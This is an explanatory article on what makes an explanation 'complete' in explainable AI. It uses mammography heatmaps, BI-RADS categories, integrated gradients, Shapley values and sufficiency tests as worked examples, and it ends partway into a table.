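# Completeness of explanations: when a saliency map covers enough for clinical use in mammography

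## Mammogram reading, saliency maps and the meaning of completeness

In research on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), an explanation of how a model produced its output is complete if it covers enough for the task the user has to carry out. Software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images of the breast, often explains its cancer score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the score. A radiologist then has to decide whether to call the woman back for more images, and later perhaps whether to take a tissue sample. The heatmap can be right about the model and still leave out most of what matters for either decision.

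### How radiologists read a mammogram

A standard examination consists of four images, two of each breast. The survey *Mammography Datasets for Neural Networks* describes the two views as craniocaudal, from top to bottom, and mediolateral oblique, at an angle. Radiologists need both because a mammogram flattens a three-dimensional organ, and normal structures that overlap in one projection can look like a lesion. They also compare the left breast with the right, and the current images with earlier ones. The earlier images help a radiologist judge whether a faint density is stable and whether an asymmetry is new or evolving, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review of 14 studies by Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026).

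Most abnormalities that radiologists report on mammograms are masses, calcifications, architectural distortions or asymmetries. The American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains the standard vocabulary for them, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), and published the current version in late 2025. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines a mass as a three-dimensional object whose contour bulges outward at least in part. Radiologists record its shape, margin and density. The margin is circumscribed if at least 75% of it is sharp, obscured if neighbouring tissue hides 25% or more of an otherwise sharp border, indistinct if any portion lacks a clear boundary, and spiculated if lines radiate from the mass. *A Bottom-Up Review of Image Analysis Methods for Suspicious Region Detection* describes spiculated and indistinct margins as suspicious findings and circumscribed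 margins as benign ones.

Calcifications are small deposits of calcium whose significance depends on their form and arrangement. Large, dense, coarse deposits are typically benign. Thin, irregular, branching ones less than half a millimetre across are suspicious, and a triangular arrangement pointing toward the nipple suggests deposits in a duct and its branches. Architectural distortion is a disturbance of the normal tissue pattern with no definite mass visible. An asymmetry is an area of glandular tissue on one side that does not meet the definition of a mass. A focal asymmetry is a small one that shows in more than one view. The radiologist compares it with the same place in the other breast and treats it with suspicion if it is new or more conspicuous than before.

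Much of the evidence therefore cannot be found at a single spot in a single image. A radiologist can identify an asymmetry only by comparing the two breasts, and a change only by comparing the examination with an older one. According to its list of changes from the 2013 edition, the newest BI-RADS manual (ACR, 2025) drops the term "developing asymmetry" because its other descriptors do not include change over time, and moves the comparison with previous examinations up to second place in the written report.

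The report ends in an assessment category, and the category determines what happens to the patient.

| Category | Assessment | What follows | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Recall for more imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms | Not applicable |
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up after six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, at most 2% |
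| 4 | Suspicious | Tissue diagnosis | Above 2%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | Tissue diagnosis | 95% or more |
| 6 | Malignancy already proven by biopsy | Follow-up with a surgeon or oncologist, and treatment | Not applicable |

Recall and biopsy are separate decisions. A radiologist recalls a woman when the first images are inconclusive, and recommends a biopsy, the usual route to a tissue diagnosis, once the likelihood of cancer passes about 2%. That threshold is low, and most women who are recalled or have a biopsy turn out not to have cancer. The biopsy decision therefore depends on fairly fine differences in appearance, such as whether the border of a mass is sharp for most of its length or blurred in one part.

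### Saliency maps and interpretable models

A saliency map, or heatmap, gives higher intensity to the image regions that had more influence on a model's prediction. The easiest method to understand is occlusion, which *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) credits to Zeiler. It covers a small patch of the image, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, then repeats this for patches all over the image. The map is bright where covering a patch changes the output a lot. Someone with access to the model's parameters can use less computation by calculating the gradient, which is how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods in mammography, combines the gradients of one convolutional layer with that layer's activations (the strength of its internal responses) to produce a coarse map.

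"Influence" means slightly different things in different saliency methods. As Gilpin and colleagues explained in 2018, each method strikes a balance between highlighting regions where the network responds strongly and regions where a change would most affect the output. Two methods can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, even when both are implemented correctly.

Heatmaps of this kind are post hoc explanations, which means that someone trains a model to predict well and then applies a separate method to explain it. An interpretable model is designed so that people can follow its decision steps. For example, a model that first classified the margin of a mass and then computed a cancer score from that class would be interpretable, provided the second step was simple enough to read. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a catalogue of properties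 for assessing explanation methods, that there can be no gap between the prediction and the explanation if the same model produces both. With a post hoc method there may be a gap, and somebody has to measure it.

Of the 14 mammography studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed, six used interpretable designs, five used post hoc saliency or attribution methods, and three explained the contribution of separate features. Interpretable designs can also produce heatmaps. One in the review, the Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier, computes a coarse saliency map of the whole mammogram as a step in its prediction and uses it to select patches for closer analysis. The map shows a radiologist where to look but not what is suspicious there, so an interpretable design does not guarantee a complete explanation.

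### The definition, and a lesion the radiologist had already found

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that XAI researchers have produced methods faster than they have worked out what the methods are for. They give completeness as one example of a property that people invoke without specifying it. They use the word to mean whether an explanation "covers enough of the relevant model behavior, evidence ..." to serve its intended use.

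In their mammography example, a saliency map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already identified. The map contains no risk factors and nothing related to a diagnosis, and it doesn't help the radiologist decide what to do next.

A heatmap helps a radiologist with only one part of the BI-RADS form, the location of a finding (which breast, which position on the clock face, how deep and how far from the nipple). It does not help with the entries for shape, margin, density or assessment category. If she has already located the finding, she learns from the map only that the model's score probably came from this lesion and not from another part of the breast. This is useful because it gives her some assurance that she and the software are assessing the same lesion, but it does not help her choose between category 3, which calls for another mammogram in six months, and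 category 4, which calls for a biopsy.

If she had instead overlooked the lesion, the same heatmap from the same model would direct her to it, and for that purpose the heatmap might be all she needed. Completeness in this sense depends on what the explanation is used for, so nobody can judge it from the explanation alone. We can use the term "required scope" for what an explanation has to cover for one stated user and one stated task.

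The example doesn't show whether the omission comes from the explanation method or the model. If a network's score depended on the blurred border of a mass and the heatmap shows only the location, the explanation method lost information that the model used, and a better method might recover it. If the network takes only the four images as input, the patient's family history played no part in the score, so an accurate explanation of the score can't include it. Filling that gap requires a different model or a radiologist who gets the information elsewhere. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) make the related point in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* that a system's capabilities set the scope of the explanations it can generate. Risk factors and next steps are often outside that scope, so the heatmap isn't responsible for every omission.

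The definition also gives no number for "enough", which depends on someone writing down the required scope. A critic could fairly object that two people may write down different scopes. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this requirement and say researchers should specify what aspects of a model an explanation covers and why that scope is enough. Few seem to do this now. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation.

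### Model behaviour, evidence and decision logic

The definition names three things that an explanation might cover, and in a mammogram they come apart quite cleanly.

Model behaviour is the pattern of outputs over many inputs. For example, a model's scores for real cancers might fall sharply when dense tissue obscures part of the mass. With an explanation that covers this behaviour, a radiologist would know that a low score in a dense breast is weak evidence against cancer. She could not learn this from one patient's heatmap, however accurate, because the pattern only appears across patients.

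Evidence is the part of the input that a particular output depended on. For one woman, it might be a group of fine, branching calcifications in the left breast, visible in both projections and absent from the mammogram taken two years earlier. A heatmap over the current image shows only where the calcifications are in one view. It does not show that they were absent from the older image, although a model with access to both examinations may have relied on that change. Pesapane and colleagues complain that many mammography studies reduce explanations to overlays on single images, which under-represent how evidence accumulates across views and across the two breasts.

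Decision logic is how the model gets from the evidence to its output. Suppose the model treats a linear arrangement of calcifications as a sign of deposits in a duct and therefore raises its score from 0.2 to 0.7, and the software flags every examination above 0.5. A radiologist who knows this can disagree with a particular step. She may think the calcifications are not in a line, and she can work out that the score would have stayed below the threshold without that step. A bright patch over the same calcifications doesn't show her which step to dispute.

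An explanation may cover one of these well and the others hardly at all. Saliency maps mainly cover evidence, and mainly its location. Whether this is a defect depends on the use, but saying that a saliency map "shows the model's reasoning" overstates what it contains.

### Other uses of the word

Several authors used "completeness" in the XAI literature before Moshkovitz and colleagues, and they meant different things by it.

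Gilpin and colleagues (2018) define completeness as describing a system's operation accurately. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Disclosing every parameter and mathematical operation always gives a perfectly complete explanation of a self-contained program such as a neural network.

Sokol and Flach mean generalisation. A user who receives an explanation for one case will want to apply it to similar cases, and completeness measures how far that works. One way to quantify it is the support set, the number of instances to which an explanation applies divided by the total number of instances:

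support = (cases to which the explanation applies) / (all cases)

Suppose a collection has 1,000 mammograms, and the explanation is "if the mass has a spiculated margin, the model's score exceeds 0.5". If 40 of the mammograms show a spiculated mass, the rule's support is 40/1,000, or 0.04. One would also check that the score does exceed 0.5 for those 40, because a rule can apply widely and be wrong. A heatmap applies only to the pixels of one image, so its support is 1/1,000. This low support may not matter to a radiologist reading one patient's mammogram, because she isn't looking for a rule that covers the other 999.

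In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) list as one limitation of existing evaluation methods that they neglected whether further explanations remained to be found. Users therefore could not tell whether they had the full explanation or whether a better one was available. For example, suppose a mammogram shows two suspicious masses and the heatmap marks only the larger one, but the model would have given almost the same score from the smaller one alone. The explanation is true, but there is a second one that the radiologist never sees. If she decides that the larger mass is a harmless cyst, she may dismiss the score too.

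Completeness also has narrower, formal definitions. Additive completeness requires the scores of all the pixels to sum to the model's output on the image minus its output on a reference image. Sufficiency requires the cited evidence alone to reproduce the prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention properties of both kinds and add that the form of completeness needed depends on the task.

The same heatmap can be complete in one of these senses and incomplete in another. If a heatmap has one accurate bright patch over the only suspicious mass in a mammogram, Yang and colleagues might find nothing further to look for, while Sokol and Flach would record a support close to zero. Gilpin and colleagues would place it low on their scale, because it lets nobody predict what the model will do with the next patient. Moshkovitz and colleagues would first need to know what the radiologist wanted the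 patch for. Their sense is the one that matters for clinical use, and it is the hardest to measure. From here on, "completeness" without an adjective has their meaning.

### Faithful, plausible and complete

Completeness is easily confused with faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Yang and colleagues call roughly this pair "fidelity" and "persuasibility", although their persuasibility also includes how useful and how easy to understand an explanation is.

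Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to a mammogram with a spiculated mass in the left breast and the hospital's name printed in a corner. The score depends on the printed name, because most of the training examinations from that hospital showed cancer. A heatmap highlighting the mass would look convincing to a radiologist but misrepresent the model, so it would be plausible without being faithful. A faithful heatmap would highlight the hospital's name, even though that would look absurd. Gilpin and colleagues use the hospital name as an example in their 2022 paper and observe that such an explanation is true to the model while the model is faulty. For an engineer looking for this sort of fault, the faithful heatmap may be nearly complete, although she would want to know how many other images the fault affects.

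If a different model's score of 0.9 does depend on the mass, the same heatmap over the mass is faithful as well as plausible. It is still incomplete for a radiologist who has already seen the mass and is considering a biopsy, because she cannot tell from it whether the score came from the spiculated border, the density or just the size.

Nobody could tell the two models apart by looking at the heatmap over the mass, which is why we should distrust the inference that a model is working properly because its highlight is in the right place. The highlight may also be in the wrong place. In a mammography benchmark that Pesapane and colleagues describe, radiologists drew boxes around lesions, and the researchers checked whether the brightest point of each heatmap fell inside a box. For three Grad-CAM-family methods, the proportion that did was between 0.30 and 0.41, although the classifier performed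 acceptably.

Pesapane and colleagues take this as a warning that visual plausibility does not guarantee faithful localisation. That reading needs a little caution, because a miss could mean either that the heatmap misrepresented the model or that the model did depend on something outside the box. Yang and colleagues class comparison with human-drawn boxes as a test of persuasibility. Such a comparison measures agreement with a radiologist, but a test of faithfulness has to involve the model.

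Tests that do involve the model include randomising its weights to see whether the heatmap changes, altering the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes, and removing those pixels from the data and retraining. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method may pass some of these tests and fail others, because each captures a different aspect of faithfulness. They regard faithfulness as typically necessary but rarely sufficient. It is necessary in the hospital example because a false heatmap covers none of the evidence the model used, however much of the breast it colours in. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow one exception, for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Usage also varies here. Gilpin and colleagues, in 2022, treat "faithfulness" and "model completeness" as synonyms, which leaves no word for an explanation that is true but incomplete.

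### Why nobody wants the complete list of weights

Adding detail to an incomplete explanation would eventually produce what Gilpin and colleagues (2018) describe as a perfectly complete one, which discloses every parameter and operation. They report that ResNet, a popular network for image classification, has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations per image. Reading one item per second, day and night, a person would need about 19 months for the parameters and a little over 300 years for the operations.

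Even a radiologist who had time to read the full list of weights would not find the word "spiculated" in it. Whatever the network computes about the border of a mass is spread over many numbers, none of which has a clinical name. Gilpin and colleagues' definition does not fit this case easily. They say that a more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. In practice, using the list this way means running the model again on a computer, and a person who has only the list cannot anticipate what the system will do.

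They describe the difficulty as a tension between completeness and interpretability. They call an explanation interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary that is meaningful to that person. The most accurate explanations are hard to read, and the most readable ones often have little predictive power. Converting the network into a form that is easier to read does not remove this tension. DeepRED, a method in their survey, converts a neural network into a decision tree that can follow the original network closely but can also be very large.

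Sokol and Flach list parsimony among the properties of a usable explanation, meaning that it should fill the most gaps with the fewest arguments. They also say its complexity should suit the recipient. For example, an explanation of an automated diagnosis should refer to observable symptoms rather than the underlying biological processes. But Yang and colleagues point out that showing users only the few most important features, while making an explanation easier to judge, deprives them of the full view of the system.

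Gilpin and colleagues (2018) repeat Herman's warning that researchers who rely on human ratings of explanations may end up with persuasive systems instead of transparent ones, because people favour simple descriptions. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. By that standard, a radiologist who knows that a heatmap shows only location can use it safely, but taking it for the model's reasons would be a mistake even if every pixel were correct.

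Interpretable models are a partial solution. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe them as models with explicit decision logic of human-scale complexity, so a person may be able to read all of it. They prefer such models where feasible, but add that many modern models have no known interpretable formulation. For those, Gilpin and colleagues proposed in 2018 that users be able to move from a simple description to a more detailed but less readable one. In mammography, this would help only if the available descriptions included the kind radiologists need. A radiologist considering a biopsy needs a description of the lesion's margin, which falls between a coloured patch and fifty million parameters. More detail about the patch or the parameters will not provide that description.

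## Attributions that add up to the model's output

A map of gradients shows only that some pixels are brighter than others. A radiologist cannot tell from it how much of a score of 0.8 came from the mass and how much from the rest of the breast. Additive completeness makes that question answerable. With A_i for the attribution, or score, of pixel i in an image of n pixels, the property is:

A_1 + A_2 + … + A_n = F(x) − F(x')

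F is the model, x is the mammogram and x' is the baseline, such as a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describes this equation as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. The best-known methods that satisfy it are integrated gradients and Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to fix a flaw in plain gradients. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the feature's value is 2, a tiny change to it doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the feature gets no credit, even though the score depends entirely on it.

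Their solution is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + t(x − x'))/∂x_i dt

The expression x' + t(x − x') is a blend of the two images. At t = 0 it is the baseline, at t = 1 it is the mammogram, and at t = 0.5 with a black baseline it is the mammogram at half its brightness. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i over all these blends, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the mammogram. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

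The sum follows in two steps. Let g(t) = F(x' + t(x − x')) be the model's output on the blend at t. As t increases, each pixel changes at the rate x_i − x'_i, so by the chain rule

g'(t) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F(x' + t(x − x'))/∂x_i

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Each term on the right becomes IG_i. Therefore Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x').

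The proof requires the gradient to exist along almost all of the path, which is usually true of neural networks. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the exception of a model that outputs the larger of two inputs, when those inputs are equal along the whole path.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of blends, called steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. Jaheen (2026) followed this procedure on digitised film mammograms in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, using a black baseline, 64 to 512 steps and the same 5% target.

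Jaheen attributed the logit, an unbounded number that the classifier converts into a probability in its last step. If the logit is −2 for the black image and 1 for the mammogram, the attributions sum to 3, while the probability rises from about 0.12 to about 0.73. The attributions correctly add up to the change in the logit, but a radiologist would probably never see that number.

### Shapley values

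Lloyd Shapley published his method in 1953 as a way of dividing the joint winnings of a group of players. Applied to a model, it adds the features one at a time in some order and credits each with the change in output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The weight is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

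Shapley values have a matching property, which game theorists call efficiency. They sum to v(all features) − v(no features). When features are added one at a time, the changes in output sum to the last output minus the first, because each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. This total is the same for every order, so averaging each feature's changes over all orders, which gives its Shapley value, preserves it. In SHAP, the widely used version that Lundberg and Lee introduced for machine learning in 2017, the property is called local accuracy: φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i = F(x), where φ_0 is the output at the baseline.

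Whoever computes the attributions must still decide how to represent an absent feature. They can replace it with its baseline value, or average the model's output over the values the feature tends to take given the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that these options give the same result only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels in a mammogram are not.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide the change in a model's output between a baseline and the input among the features. The total depends only on those two endpoints, but each feature's share depends on the path between them. Integrated gradients use a straight line, changing all features together, while Shapley values average over the n! paths that change n features one at a time. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both.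 Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

### What a correct total is good for

Additive completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Suppose the score is 0.8, the baseline score is 0, and the attributions inside a mass sum to 0.5. The attributions outside the mass must then sum to 0.3. An engineer can look for the pixels responsible and might find the hospital's name in the corner of the image. She could not tell whether the remainder was large or negligible if the map showed only relative brightness.

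Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and say it is clearly desirable when people use the score as a number and not just to pick the top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. A cancer score that a clinic compares with a threshold is arguably a similar case. When they applied their method to a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. These percentages would mean little without a fixed total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say completeness gives meaning to each attribution's size and to its sign, which indicates whether the input raised or lowered the output.

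A proof about an attribution method also avoids a problem with empirical tests. When researchers test a heatmap by altering the highlighted pixels, the model's score may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method or from artefacts of the altered data.

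Absurd attributions can also satisfy completeness. Dividing the 0.8 equally among all the pixels gives the correct total but a uniformly grey map. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore combined completeness with other requirements, such as assigning zero to any feature that doesn't affect the model's output, and claimed that only methods that follow a path from baseline to input meet them all.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false as stated. The claim relied on a theorem about cost sharing, which assumes that extra demand never makes a project cheaper, but changing a pixel can lower a cancer score. The paper repaired the claim by adding a requirement that no attribution is negative if moving the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values never lowers the output. Any average over suitable paths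 still meets the requirements, so they do not identify a single correct heatmap.

### The same attributions from different models

Two hypothetical models score a mammogram using two findings, a spiculated margin (a) and a group of fine, branching calcifications (b). Each variable is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, and the baseline is 0 for both. The first model multiplies the variables, F = ab, and the second averages them, F = (a + b)/2.

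| Findings present | Output of F = ab | Output of F = (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Spiculated margin only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calcifications only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For a patient with both findings, the straight path sets a = b = t. In the product model, the gradient with respect to a is b, which equals t along the path. Its average from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so IG_a = (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5, and by symmetry IG_b = 0.5. In the averaging model, both gradients are 0.5 everywhere, so again IG_a = IG_b = 0.5.

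Shapley values give the same attributions. In the product model, the margin contributes 0 if it is added before the calcifications and 1 if it is added after them, for an average of 0.5. In the averaging model, it contributes 0.5 in either order. The calcifications also get 0.5 in both models. In all four calculations, the attributions sum to exactly 1, the model's output minus its output at the baseline.

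Suppose the radiologist decides that the calcifications are an artefact. Without them, the product model's score drops to 0 and the averaging model's to 0.5. She may well want to biopsy in one case and not in the other, but she cannot tell from the attributions which case applies. A model that needs only one of the two findings, F = a + b − ab, also attributes 0.5 to each, but its score would stay at 1.

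The attributions add up as completeness requires, but they don't show the model's decision logic. Choosing a better path would not fix this. If a model takes two findings, each present or absent, its logic consists of four outputs, and two attributions cannot encode four arbitrary numbers. With ten findings, there would be ten attributions for 1,024 combinations. Sundararajan and colleagues say in the conclusion of their 2017 paper that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic of the network.

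Sarpong and Commey describe two extensions that assign credit to pairs of features, Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index. In the example, the part of the output that neither finding produces alone is F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0). It is 1 for the product model, 0 for the averaging model and −1 for the model that needs only one finding, so it would answer the radiologist's question. But an image of a million pixels has about 500 billion pairs of pixels, few of which mean anything to a person. Pairwise credit looks useful mainly when a model works with a short list of named findings.

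### Evidence for and against cancer can cancel

Two mammograms each score 0.1 above the baseline. In one, a faint density has an attribution of +0.1 and everything else has zero. In the other, a spiculated mass has +0.9 and a patch of coarse, benign-looking calcifications has −0.8. Both sets of attributions add up to 0.1, but a radiologist would want to look again at the mammogram with the mass.

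The individual attributions preserve the difference if the display shows both signs. Sundararajan and colleagues showed both in their work on diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, using green for positive attributions and red for negative. The edges of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, and they concluded that the network relied mainly on the boundary. A single sum for each lesion would have partly hidden this pattern.

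Researchers often discard the signs of the attributions. Jaheen scored only the positive part of each map. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, averaged absolute values. Either choice may be reasonable for finding important regions, but the resulting values no longer add up to the model's output. In the mammogram with the mass, the positive part sums to 0.9 and the absolute values sum to 1.7, while the true difference is 0.1.

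Positive and negative attributions sometimes cancel only because of the path along which gradients are integrated. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small network to separate points in two crescent shapes. The output was nearly the same for all points well inside one crescent. For some of these points, integrated gradients gave the correct sum but assigned a large positive value to one coordinate and a large negative value to the other, because the straight line from the baseline ran mostly through a region of steep gradients.

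They propose a further requirement, no-cancellation completeness, under which the absolute attributions must sum to the absolute difference in output:

Σ_i |A_i| = |F(x) − F(x')|

One paper requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the size of the change in output. To meet this requirement, it replaces the straight line from baseline to input with a path that avoids steep gradients as far as possible. It states a theorem that a path has this property if and only if it is the shortest one when the model's gradients define distance. As worded, the theorem cannot hold for every model. For F = 2a − b, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, the gradients are constant, so every path attributes 2 to a and −1 to b. The absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by 1. The requirement also seems wrong for medicine, where some findings do count against cancer. An explanation of a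 mammogram should keep negative evidence that the model used and remove only what the path created.

The experimental results are promising but narrow. On 100 everyday photographs, hiding the pixels that the new method ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than hiding those ranked highest by ordinary integrated gradients. The new method scored 0.27 on a summary measure of this effect, against 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.16 for a random ranking. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and the new method took about 840 seconds per image, compared with about one second for integrated gradients. For image models, it also uses an approximation that does not compute the true shortest path.

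### Black pixels and evidence that something is missing

If a pixel has the same value in the image and in the baseline, the factor (x_i − x'_i) is zero and so is the pixel's attribution, however much the model depends on that pixel. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always get zero attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies a blackbird. In Salek and Enguehard's illustration, integrated gradients mark black jets as unimportant in a photograph that the model classifies by those jets.

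With a black baseline, dark pixels get little attribution even if they aren't fully black. If two pixels have the same average gradient and brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.1, the brighter one gets eight times the attribution. The sharp border of a mass in a mammogram may be a contrast between white tissue and dark fat, and a black baseline shifts attribution toward the white tissue. A white baseline instead reduces the attribution of bright pixels, and fully white pixels, which may include calcifications, get zero.

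Evidence that consists of an absence is even harder to attribute. If a model detects an asymmetry by comparing the two breasts, as a radiologist does, the dark area in the other breast is part of its evidence, but with a black baseline that area receives almost no attribution. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in other medical data. In a chest X-ray, the sign of a collapsed lung may be a missing lung boundary. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, the sign may be the absence of normal contractions, which appears as low values. A baseline of zeros matches those values and suppresses the attribution where it should be largest.

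The total is correct in all these cases because the baseline defines it. In the two-finding example, changing the baseline to a patient who has the spiculated margin but no calcifications, (1, 0), changes the product model's attributions from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey, who use the same product in their survey, regard both results as valid because they are comparisons with different baselines. For the averaging model, the new baseline gives (0, 0.5). Using more than one baseline can therefore distinguish two models that have identical attributions when the baseline is (0, 0).

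Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. The EEG study ran integrated gradients with both zeros and random noise because the results may depend on the choice. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a paper on microscope slides of tissue, rejects zeros and dataset averages. It explains slides with tumours by using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline.

Geiger and colleagues argue that the baseline should be an image that the model scores as neutral, that could plausibly be a real scan, and that differs little from the patient's own. They use a generative model to produce what is in effect the same scan without the disease. If the edit were perfect, only the diseased pixels would differ from the baseline, so only those pixels could have a nonzero attribution.

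They tested the idea on oesophageal recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, but not on mammograms. Replacing a baseline of zeros with the best healthy baseline reduced the proportion of attribution outside the region experts had outlined from 0.85 to 0.72 for the oesophageal recordings, from 0.92 to 0.85 for the chest X-rays, and from 0.65 to 0.60 for the brain scans. Most of the attribution still lay outside the outlines. Randomly chosen healthy scans from other people worked less well as baselines, which suggests that resemblance to the patient matters.

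Like the comparison with radiologists' boxes, these figures are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues also removed pixels in order of importance to see how quickly the classifier lost confidence. Confidence did not fall quickly even for a map they had confined to the outlined region, and they did not treat the test as a measure of faithfulness. One explanation they consider is that the classifier used information outside the outlines.

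A healthy baseline could hide a mammography model's reliance on a hospital's name. Suppose the model gives a high score only when the image contains both a mass and a certain hospital's name, so that F = ab, where a is the name and b is the mass. Removing the mass but leaving the name gives the baseline (1, 0). The model's output on this baseline is 0, as Geiger and colleagues require, and the attributions are 0 for the name and 1 for the mass. The map looks excellent because it credits only the mass. A black baseline would have divided the credit equally and shown the engineer that the name was involved.

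## Testing whether the cited evidence is enough to reproduce the prediction

Attributions can add up to a model's score without showing what the model would predict from the highlighted pixels alone. Suppose a model gives a mammogram a cancer score of 0.90 and the heatmap marks a mass. An engineer can blank out everything except the mass and run the model again. If the score stays close to 0.90, the heatmap is sufficient, meaning the highlighted evidence is enough to reproduce the prediction.

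### Keeping only the highlighted pixels

The engineer first ranks the pixels by attribution and keeps the top share, for example 10%. She replaces the others with a fill, such as uniform grey or a blurred copy of the image, because the network needs a value for every pixel. Then she runs the model on this composite and subtracts the new score from the old one:

sufficiency loss = s(x) − s(x with only R)

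Here s is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, x is the whole mammogram and R is the set of selected pixels. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take this formula from DeYoung and colleagues, who devised it for text and deleted words. The same researchers also ran the test the other way round, deleting the selected evidence and keeping the rest:

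comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

If a model scores the full image 0.90 and the mass alone 0.85, the sufficiency loss is 0.05. A smaller loss is better because it means the mass alone comes closer to reproducing the prediction. If the score drops to 0.20 when the mass is removed, comprehensiveness is 0.70. Here a larger value is better, since it means the prediction depends more on the mass.

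The sufficiency formula works badly when a model also uses evidence against cancer. Suppose a mammogram scores 0.60 because a spiculated mass raises the score and a patch of coarse, benign-looking calcifications lowers it. With only the mass visible, the score might rise to 0.95. The loss would then be 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, which counts as better than a perfect match even though the mass alone does not reproduce the prediction. Using the absolute difference would avoid this.

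*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches directly for sufficient evidence, which most heatmap methods do not do. SEAMS starts with a soft mask over the image and adjusts it over many rounds. In each round, it fills the area outside the mask with distorted and blurred copies of the same image, runs the model, and changes the mask to keep the output close to the original while using fewer pixels.

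The comparison used everyday photographs, keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest from neighbouring pixels. The average probability of the original class was 74% for SEAMS, 51% for integrated gradients and 14% for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. With 20% of the pixels, SEAMS reached 80% and integrated gradients 75%. Much of SEAMS's advantage over integrated gradients therefore depends on how few pixels the test keeps.

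### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion tests avoid choosing a single cut-off. In a deletion test, the engineer starts with the whole image and replaces pixels with the fill, most important first, recording the score as she goes. In an insertion test, she starts with only fill and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test gives a curve of scores, and the area under the curve summarises the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that if a heatmap highlights the right regions, the insertion curve rises steeply and the deletion curve falls steeply, so a good heatmap has a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

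These illustrative scores come from one mammogram:

| Share of pixels changed | Score during insertion | Score during deletion |
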